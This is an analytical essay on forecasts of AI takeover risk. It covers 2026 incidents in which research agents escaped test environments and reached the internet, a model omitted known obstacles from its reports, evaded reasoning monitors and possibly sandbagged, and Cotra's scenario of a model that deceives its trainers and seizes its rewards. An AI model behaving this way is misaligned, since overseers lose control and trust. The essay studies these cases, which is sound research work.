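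OpenAI also accepted an alignment tax. It put misalignment monitoring on every external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, which it said required significant computing power. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company competing only on price and convenience would have omitted these safeguards, unless it feared that an incident would cost more.

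OpenAI mentions no competitor in either document and does not invoke the clause about rivals' releases. Its stated motive is to make the benefits of AI widely available, which is closer to meeting demand than to beating rivals. Companies seldom say they are releasing something because they fear a competitor, so the omission doesn't rule out rivalry, but anyone who cites Astra as a product of the race has to infer that motive.

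### After the September pause

The second training pause was broader than the first but did not last longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it was restarting reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI also reported that the agents had found no easily exploitable route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors.

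METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the safety of AI systems, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

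OpenAI kept releasing products during the 11-day training pause. Its list of releases dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. These releases don't contradict the pause, since a company can have good reason to trust a finished model while it repairs the environment in which it trains the next one. But because OpenAI could keep selling while its research was interrupted, a forecaster should treat the pause as a smaller sacrifice than "OpenAI paused" suggests.

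The releases continued through the autumn:

- On 7 October OpenAI began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide.
- On 26 October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating computers at scale.
- On 5 November it gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work.
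- In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and to outside developers, as described in InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

OpenAI published its safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes the report's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released externally that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning an ability to speed up AI research. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

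Thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly, but doubts its extra monitoring would be enough when it matters most. He thinks flat scores on alignment tests mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also suspects the model deliberately underperformed on some biology tests. This is a guess based on uneven results, which may just reflect noisy tests.

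The autumn releases are relevant to Carlsmith's doubts about warning shots. OpenAI responded to its incidents with new safeguards and several halts, but within two months of the September pause it had released a more capable model that was harder to monitor in some respects. OpenAI would say its protections had improved over the same period. They may have improved by more than the danger grew, but outsiders have no measurement of the danger that would settle this.

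### Incidents without a release

No customer had ever used the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is a poor example of a company deploying a misaligned system under competitive pressure. OpenAI identified the model as an internal research model that it had not intended for public release. The system that reached the internet in September was also a research model, and Anthropic's three breaches happened during evaluations. In all of these cases, the system affected the outside world before anyone had judged it safe enough to do so.

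Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment. It differs from the routes in which a developer is deceived, overconfident or knowingly reckless about a release, because here the developer never decides to release the system. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether companies find misaligned systems attractive to deploy. They are examples of the kind of escape that the invented chain in the first section left out.

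The boundary is less clear for systems that a company uses internally. A company that gives a model the job of running experiments, with access to servers and other agents, has deliberately handed over some influence. A model in a training exercise has no such job, although it may have some of the same tools.

Competition could still have contributed to the incidents, because people decided how soon to train these models and how thoroughly to isolate them. If they left gaps in that isolation because they had incentives to hurry, haste was a structural cause.

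Some of the evidence fits that explanation. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring within weeks of the July attack, so at least some of those measures were feasible beforehand. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that rapid progress in its research had made its work on safeguards more urgent, which suggests that the safeguards had been lagging. Another research model got online about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

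But a developer that wasn't rushing might have had the same incidents. Engineers often learn which precautions they need only when something goes wrong, and OpenAI's agents later found software flaws that nobody had known about. Installing a safeguard quickly after an accident doesn't prove that anyone had rejected it to save time. Making as strong a case here as for the Uber crash would require evidence that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic had asked for better isolation and that managers had refused because of the schedule.

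Even then, the haste may not have come from rivalry. A company with no competitors would still lose research time by isolating its models more carefully, and most of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Demand and this externality could explain the missing precautions, as they did for the monopolist in the earlier calculation. Evidence that managers had compared their schedule with a competitor's would point to rivalry.

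### Promises to slow down together

If competition keeps companies from pausing for longer, they have a reason to seek an agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

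Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down, but they could make a slowdown easier to agree on. An independent observer could supply the trust that developers need in the game described by Askell and colleagues. Evaluators could also provide the "strong evidence" about competitors that Anthropic requires before its second promise applies. But that promise depends on every competitor close to a highly capable model, so one company that refused to admit evaluators could keep it from taking effect.

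On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. If it works, it may catch careless practices at the companies that signed. A company that cheats loses only its reputation, so the accord does little to change the incentives of one that expects to gain a lot by being first.

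These promises are evidence that executives see competition as a problem, or at least find it useful to say so. They are weak evidence that the companies will coordinate, because the part of Amodei's proposal that requires sacrifice is an agreed pace, and neither company committed to one.

### Small stakes and few cases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two companies, and much of it is self-reported. A developer that never checks what its agents are doing has no incidents to disclose or pauses to announce. Carlsmith's fourth premise depends heavily on the least careful developers, and the conduct of two companies that looked for problems and published what they found is weak evidence of how those developers behave.

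The stakes were also low compared with those in a takeover estimate. In terms of the earlier formula, OpenAI's pauses suggest that the expected damage outweighed the value of a few weeks in 2026. With a system that could run a whole research division, a few weeks might be worth far more. The chance of disaster might also be greater, but if a company counts only its own losses, the damage it counts can't exceed what it has. The 2026 cases don't show whether the expected damage or the value of a few weeks would grow faster.

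A forecaster might be undecided between two theories. In the first, developers hold back whenever their tests look bad, even if they lose the lead. In the second, they hold back only when they would give up little by doing so. Both theories predict short pauses in 2026. If the forecaster thinks such pauses were 90% likely under the first theory and 70% likely under the second, seeing them should raise the credence in the first from 50% to only about 56%. It would be much better evidence if a developer gave up a large and lasting lead because of a bad test result, or released a system after its own tests had shown it seeking power.

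## What forecasters who reject the estimate disagree about

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to read Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his six premises. Twelve of these reviews are public, and their overall risk estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Some reviewers disagree with Carlsmith about the AI systems, and others about the people who will deploy them.

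### The reviewers' numbers

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, gave the highest total in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland came next, Lifland in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, was closer to Carlsmith. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, and Aschenbrenner (2021) were both far below Carlsmith in their answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The philosopher Thorstad gave the lowest total.

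| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
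| First anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares chose his six figures quickly, for comparison, and they multiply to 69%. His higher headline figure comes from a chain of three premises. The other four reviewers gave totals of 12%, 3.5%, 2% and less than 0.001%.

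Disagreement about timing explains less of the spread in the estimates than one might expect. Thorstad and the anonymous reviewer both thought APS systems more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, yet both gave a lower overall risk. Aschenbrenner thought them much less likely, but he calculated that even with Carlsmith's 65%, his total would be only about 1.3%.

### One gap, divided up

Lifland's 30% is 5.8 times Carlsmith's 5.1%. The two agree on premises 1 and 6, so the whole gap comes from the other four. Each premise's contribution to the gap depends on the ratio between the two credences rather than the difference, because the credences are multiplied together. Going from 10% to 20% on a premise doubles the total, as does going from 40% to 80%.

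The four ratios between Lifland's credences and Carlsmith's multiply to 5.8, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 5.8. Each premise's share of that sum is its share of the gap.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 0.118 | 7% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% | 1.875 | 0.629 | 36% |
| 4 | 65% | 90% | 1.385 | 0.325 | 18% |
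| 5 | 40% | 80% | 2 | 0.693 | 39% |
| All four | | | 5.84 | 1.765 | 100% |

Premises 3 to 5 account for 93% of the gap between Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates, and each mixes technical claims with claims about institutions. Premise 3 requires both that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith's 40% might combine a 50% chance that alignment is hard with an 80% chance that misaligned systems still look attractive, and Lifland's 75% might combine 94% and 80%. Their disagreement on this premise would then be entirely about engineering. But the figures could equally be 80% and 50% for Carlsmith and 80% and 94% for Lifland, in which case they would disagree only about the judgement of the people buying and deploying the systems. Premise 3 accounts for 36% of the gap in both cases.

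In his written review, Lifland complains that Carlsmith's chain of premises makes it hard to account for the number of actors, because it leads readers to ask how likely a particular system or set of systems is to disempower humanity. He would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor will deploy such a system. He borrows the idea of a "win condition" from board games, meaning a position from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. In one example, the major developers have agreed to slow down, weaker AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the time to work on alignment.

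The difference matters because the danger lasts until the world reaches such a position. If there were a 3% chance each year that somebody would deploy a system that takes over, the chance over thirty years would be about 60%. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. He objected to a broader focus on winning, since a good future also requires avoiding disasters unrelated to misalignment.

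Part of Lifland's disagreement is therefore structural, but he also thinks alignment is harder than Carlsmith does, and he doesn't say how much of his 75% comes from each.

### Doubts about the machines

Garfinkel is the clearest example of a reviewer who accepts Carlsmith's view of institutions but rejects much of his view of the technology. The discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind more than any other part of the report, and he especially liked the story of the engineered chimpanzees. He largely agreed with the chapter on deployment, but he gave premise 3 a probability of only 15%.

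Garfinkel explains his doubts with a toy car that can switch its engine on. Doing so makes a vast number of journeys possible, so it is the best first move for almost any goal about where the car should go. In that sense, the engine is like power. But if people want the engine off, they can penalise the car whenever it switches the engine on, and it will soon learn not to. Giving the car a thousand more speeds makes the engine even more useful without making this training any harder. He concludes that an action can be useful for nearly every goal and still be easy to train away.

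He concedes that a system that plans may be more dangerous than the car, because its trainers might not notice a bad plan forming. But he finds it hard to see how training that consistently punishes coercion could produce a system that conquers the world. He thinks it is an open question whether keeping a useful AI system safe is like keeping planes from crashing, which takes hard engineering work, or like keeping trousers from exploding, which doesn't.

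Carlsmith replied that he worries more about trainers rewarding good behaviour that a system produces for bad reasons, such as a plan to gain power later, than about their rewarding visibly bad behaviour. The exchange is almost entirely about how training works, and a treaty between developers would not settle it.

Thorstad's doubts are also mainly about the machines. He wanted a better argument that power-seeking follows from having goals, and he was sceptical that any disempowerment would be permanent. Premises 3 and 5 account for 84% of the logarithmic gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. He also gave premises 2 and 4 lower credences than Carlsmith did, but using Carlsmith's credences for those two would raise his total only to about 0.0002%.

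### Doubts about the people in charge

Soares thinks humanity will probably fail even if alignment is not especially hard, because alignment only has to take longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He expects that time to be short unless the whole world makes a huge effort to coordinate, which he considers out of reach.

He also doubts that a misaligned system has to look attractive to be deployed. In one case he imagines, a developer finds its system planning to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing, despite warnings that this removes only the visible symptoms. In another, the staff who notice the flaws have too little standing in the company to be heard. In a third, a state has obtained a copy of the code and deployed it carelessly, so the original team decides that its own deployment would be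 less risky than the state's. Only the third case depends on rivalry, since the first two could happen at a company with no competitors.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith called the third case "pretty imaginable", but he expected company leaders to react much more strongly if they saw a system planning to kill everyone. He added that incompetence can make people safer, because the public is often suspicious of new technology and overreacts to small accidents.

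Soares and Carlsmith disagreed in a similar way about warning shots. Soares described the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. If they couldn't stop a handful of academics, he argued, they had little chance against enormous business interests. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He thought an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to bans on AI research and even threats of war against countries that continued it.

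Soares accepted that a disaster of that kind might be enough to change people's minds, but he didn't expect one, because a system capable of so much harm would probably be capable of killing everyone. The disagreement had shifted from politics to how quickly AI capabilities will grow. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and said he was considering revising premise 5 to tie it more closely to premise 4. This may partly explain why his own estimate later rose above 10%.

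Kokotajlo was similarly pessimistic. He thought much of the case for optimism depended on warning shots, but he saw many ways the world might not get suitable ones and expected an inadequate response even if it did. He also expected alignment to be difficult, and his median date for APS systems was 2030, which leaves institutions little time to improve. His 90% for premise 4 could therefore come from either kind of pessimism.

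Nanda thought Carlsmith's account of deployment relied too heavily on people rationally weighing benefits and drawbacks, and put too little emphasis on their biases. This objection doesn't necessarily involve competition.

The first anonymous reviewer was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premises 1, 3 and 5 but gave premise 4 only 10%. The reviewer expected warning shots and repeated correction to prevent very damaging failures, and rejected the comparison with climate change because so few actors can build an APS system. If the reviewer had given premise 4 Carlsmith's 65%, the total would have been almost 15%. No other review in the table depends so clearly on confidence that people will respond well.

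Aschenbrenner's argument is the most unusual because he counts competition as a protection. He regards society as a collection of badly behaved people, companies and states that keep one another in check. Amazon has great power and goals that differ from the public's, yet laws and markets more or less direct it towards useful ends. He expects similar constraints on misaligned AI systems, because one that tried to take over would face many others, including rival militaries' AI. If he is right, some of the rivalry that makes deployment more likely also makes takeover harder.

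Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems helps humans only if humans can still compete. People have always restrained one another, but this has not given chimpanzees any power. He imagines a world full of AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These systems might hold one another in check indefinitely while humans lose control of everything they care about.

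Aschenbrenner also thinks governments are too cautious about new technology. In 2020, no country ran trials that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the coronavirus, although he thought this could have brought vaccines at least six months earlier and given the first country a huge advantage. This is a good counterexample to the claim that states will always take risks to get ahead. However, a government that approves a vaccine too early is blamed when it goes wrong, whereas an AI company may be able to deploy a system internally without asking anyone.

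### The trouble with long chains

Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but his overall probability was 65%. Some of the difference may come from routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover. He also gave some weight to the opinions of people more pessimistic than he was, and he worried that multiplying credences for many premises produces estimates that are too low.

The blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy", which Soares explains with a forecaster who gives every premise about 50% in order to seem reasonably uncertain. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these totals, and Soares suspects that the multi-premise format produced much of it.

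He shows how the same habit can produce the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers who take it seriously. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three. He thinks some arguments do have many independent parts, and a forecaster has to judge how many in each case.

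The worry is greatest when several premises share a cause, and weak coordination is an obvious candidate. The next table uses invented numbers for two equally likely worlds.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4, given 3 | Premise 5, given 3 and 4 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coordination | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Poor coordination | 60% | 80% | 60% | 28.8% |
| Simple average | 40% | 55% | 35% | |

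The probability that all three premises come true is the average of the last column, 14.7%. A forecaster who multiplied the three simple averages would mistakenly get only 7.7%. If premises 3 and 4 have come true, the probability that the world is the badly coordinated one rises from 50% to 89%, so the right figure for premise 5 is about 54%, not 35%.

Carlsmith named a generally incompetent response by civilisation as one possible common cause. But he saw little connection between how well people respond and how easy alignment is, so he didn't expect a single factor to drive every step in the chain.

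Forecasters still argue about whether multiplying the conditional probabilities of several premises tends to make an estimate too low. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* says that the blogger of that name makes this mistake. The blogger accepts that people make it, but points out that they also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. A critic who thinks a particular estimate is too low has to show which premise has the wrong conditional probability, because the use of multiplication alone doesn't prove it.

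### What the superforecasters doubted

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess Carlsmith's argument. They answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one about the multiple stage fallacy. They worked alone at first, then discussed their forecasts on a shared platform and made final changes in May 2023. The figures below are medians.

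| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a joint probability of 42% to his 21%. They thought it more likely that developers would want APS systems, and that misaligned but attractive systems would be easier to build than aligned ones. But they were much more optimistic about what would happen if those premises held, giving about a 1% chance that such systems would do a trillion dollars of damage and then disempower humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 26%.

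Carlsmith's reasons for premise 4 are largely institutional, but the medians don't establish that the superforecasters had more faith in regulation and coordination. A forecaster could reach 25% by expecting governments to act early, or by expecting misaligned systems to be clumsy and easy to switch off. The same ambiguity applies to premise 5, which shows the largest difference, a factor of eight.

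The group's medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of its overall figure. That doesn't prove that anyone committed the multiple stage fallacy, because the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median on the next. The group also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Some of the gap with Carlsmith may therefore come from disagreement about when a catastrophe would happen.

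Carlsmith did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive and changed his estimate only a little. He was unsure how much weight to give their records on shorter-term questions, and he saw less reason to defer to them on premise 6, which he regarded as largely a matter of ethics.

### A search for cruxes

To find out more directly what people disagree about, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants in April and May 2023 for the project it published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant 31.

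The worried and sceptical forecasters barely converged. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

Society's response was one of four long-term disagreements the institute identified. The other three are mostly technical: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The institute did not estimate how much each of the four contributes to the gap, so we can't infer from the list how much is due to society's response.

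Institutions were less prominent among the cruxes due to be settled by 2030. The worried group's best questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that had visibly sought power. One of the strongest questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even a top crux would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups in expectation. These results suggest that news about treaties or company conduct would have changed the participants' forecasts less than a frightening demonstration. However, the format favoured questions with clear answers by 2030, and it is hard to write such a question about an inadequate response to a future emergency.

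The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Sceptics who expect four centuries of gradual change have reason to expect institutions to adapt, whatever their view of those institutions today.

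All of these forecasts predate the incidents of 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests. The sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, so their 0.12% forecast is a poor guide to their current views. Some of the reviewers have stated their views more recently. Soares and Yudkowsky argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that extinction is close to certain if developers build superintelligence with current methods. Thorstad maintained his doubts about power-seeking in a 2026 paper, and Kokotajlo published new figures the same year.

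## Estimates that state the level of coordination

Most of the forecasters in the previous section gave one probability for takeover without saying how well they expected companies and states to coordinate. A few others estimate the risk under a stated coordination regime, meaning an assumed level of agreement and political will among developers and governments. A reader who expects a different regime can then use a different number.

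### Cotra's three conditions

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of AI progress Carlsmith used for his first premise, made a race one of the conditions of her argument. In 2022, Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold:

- Companies aggressively train the most powerful systems they can, without pausing before those systems could defeat all of humanity. She calls this "racing forward".
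- Training on human feedback across many kinds of task, with ever larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces systems that can do frontier scientific research on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against takeover.

Her argument follows an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Human evaluators reward Alex for good work and safe behaviour. But they make predictable mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by deceiving them, and it understands its own training well enough to notice. It learns to always look safe and to cheat when that increases its reward. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, which change the world's technology so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing. Alex can now better achieve its goals, whatever they are, by taking control of its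 rewards and preventing humans from regaining that control. If Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex will probably become more patient.

The first condition mentions racing, but it describes only what companies do, not why. A monopolist in a hurry to earn money would meet it as fully as a company afraid of being overtaken. Cotra brings in rivalry when she explains why she doubts that developers will stop in time. If enormously powerful systems are possible, she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race to build them, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first.

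The third condition can also hold without a rival. Cotra thinks ordinary safety work, such as stopping a model from deleting a customer's code or using prejudiced language, is enough to make the model commercially and politically acceptable. A company could do this work conscientiously and still release a system that would take over. Its managers would be deceived or overconfident, and might never have faced a choice between safety and speed.

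Cotra assumed the first and third conditions, without claiming they are true, to set aside arguments about how people would respond to warning signs. She left the question of what happens without them to later posts by her colleague Holden Karnofsky. She thinks the world could coordinate to be more careful, but only after a lot of preparation. She puts the risk above 50% if all three conditions hold, and gives no figure for other cases. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of all three holding would get more than 20 percentage points of risk from her argument, and would still have to estimate the risk in the other 60% of cases.

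She also simplified the story in ways that made it more frightening than the future she thought most likely. In the story, progress is sudden, and Alex cannot affect the outside world until Magma deploys it. The second simplification now looks too favorable to developers, since models broke out of training and test environments in 2026.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers five regimes, Plans A through E. Each plan describes the safety work that would be possible with a given amount of political will.

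| Plan | Political will | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled rise in capabilities |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company has little support from the rest of it | A limited amount of computing power |
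| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | Almost nothing |

Under Plan C, the company uses its few months to prepare a handoff, in which AI systems take over the remaining work. Greenblatt expects the handoff to be rushed and possibly "janky". Under Plan D, the small team tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems it has and to make a handoff plausibly safe. Plan E leaves so little to work with that the priority is to create more political will.

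Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Even so, he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This makes sense if Plan A is unlikely to happen whatever safety researchers do, because working on it would then do little to reduce the risk.

To turn conditional estimates like these into one overall probability, a forecaster also has to say how likely each regime is:

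P(takeover) = the sum, over all regimes, of P(regime) × P(takeover | regime)

The result is an average of the risks, weighted by the probabilities of the regimes. It is valid only if the regimes cover every possibility and do not overlap. If Plan A and Plan E were the only possibilities and equally likely, the total using Greenblatt's risks would be 50% × 7% + 50% × 75% = 41%, which is 34 percentage points above the risk under Plan A. These weights are only illustrative, and a realistic calculation needs to include the regimes in between.

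### Holding back until 2040

In July 2026 Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which something like Plan A succeeds. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors present the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it.

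*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, describes how the agreement works. In 2029 the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare the chips they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. Within a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it open to the public. By 2035 AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and developers pause again to work on alignment.

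The proposal also covers what would happen if the deal collapsed. Chips would accumulate during a long slowdown, so a race that restarted in 2035 could go much faster than one in 2029. Under the proposal, China would therefore build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy its data centres before the other seized them. A country that abandoned the deal would lose most of the computing power it had gained since signing.

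In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains why he thinks the delay is necessary. Misaligned systems may hide their aims, and developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain with a different design. He also expects the alignment tax to include time, which a developer going as fast as possible can't spare. Even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people.

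A supplement by Lifland compares the recommended plan with four alternatives. Hamamoto reports his estimated chances of avoiding a misaligned takeover, which the table shows as risks of takeover. The supplement also gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan happening.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Chance of happening (five authors) |
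|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries verify an international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own developers through regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading developer uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Developers race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

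Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Some of the plans differ from those with the same letters in Greenblatt's post. Plan D here is a race between whole companies, whereas in Greenblatt's post it was about a small team with little support. A company that spent less than 1% on safety would be following an even worse Plan E, which isn't in the table.

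### How safe is Plan A?

The 80,000 Hours summary gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens, while the supplement gives 3–15%. The summary's looser wording could explain its higher range, since an agreement might resemble Plan A without meeting the supplement's definition.

The estimates of the danger under Plan A are harder to reconcile. Greenblatt gave a 7% risk for his own Plan A in 2025. In 2026, *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, reported its co-authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover under Plan A. These ranged from 70% to 81%, for a risk of 19–30%. In the podcast, Kokotajlo mentions a roughly 15% risk of "total catastrophe". That phrase could also cover a world war or a permanent dictatorship, so one would expect a higher figure than for takeover alone, but his figure is lower than every takeover estimate in *AI 2040*.

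The estimates may differ because the forecasters had different events in mind. Lifland's supplement considers what happens if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and some attempts will fail. Even the 28% for the best plan in the table may therefore include futures in which the agreement collapses and the race starts again. If so, it isn't an estimate of the danger that would remain without a race. Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% make more sense if they refer to a slowdown that governments actually carry out.

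The estimates have also changed since publication. Kokotajlo had revised his view of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A by the time he recorded an interview with Lawfare on 3 August, a week after the other podcast. He was encouraged that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow development. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees to a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because this is politically easier and would make an agreement with China more likely.

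With that change, the formula can count the same future twice. For example, a country that regulates its own developers in 2027 and signs a treaty in 2029 passes through Plan C+ on the way to Plan A. To avoid this, the forecaster has to decide in advance which plan such a future belongs to.

### Adding up the regimes

Lifland's risks allow a fuller calculation, but the weights have to be invented. The weights in the next table fall within the authors' ranges, but the result isn't any author's own forecast. The last row covers everything else, including an indefinite halt, which might be safer, and Plan E, which would be more dangerous. The risk in that row is also invented.

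| Regime | Weight | Takeover risk | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| Plan B | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Plan C+ | 15% | 55% | 8.3 points |
| Plan C | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| Plan D | 40% | 75% | 30.0 points |
| Anything else | 10% | 60% | 6.0 points |
| All regimes | 100% | | about 61% |

The total is 33 points higher than the risk under Plan A, or a little more than double. Almost half of the total comes from Plan D, the most dangerous and most likely plan in the supplement. Competition may not account for all 33 points, because a world without it wouldn't automatically follow Plan A.

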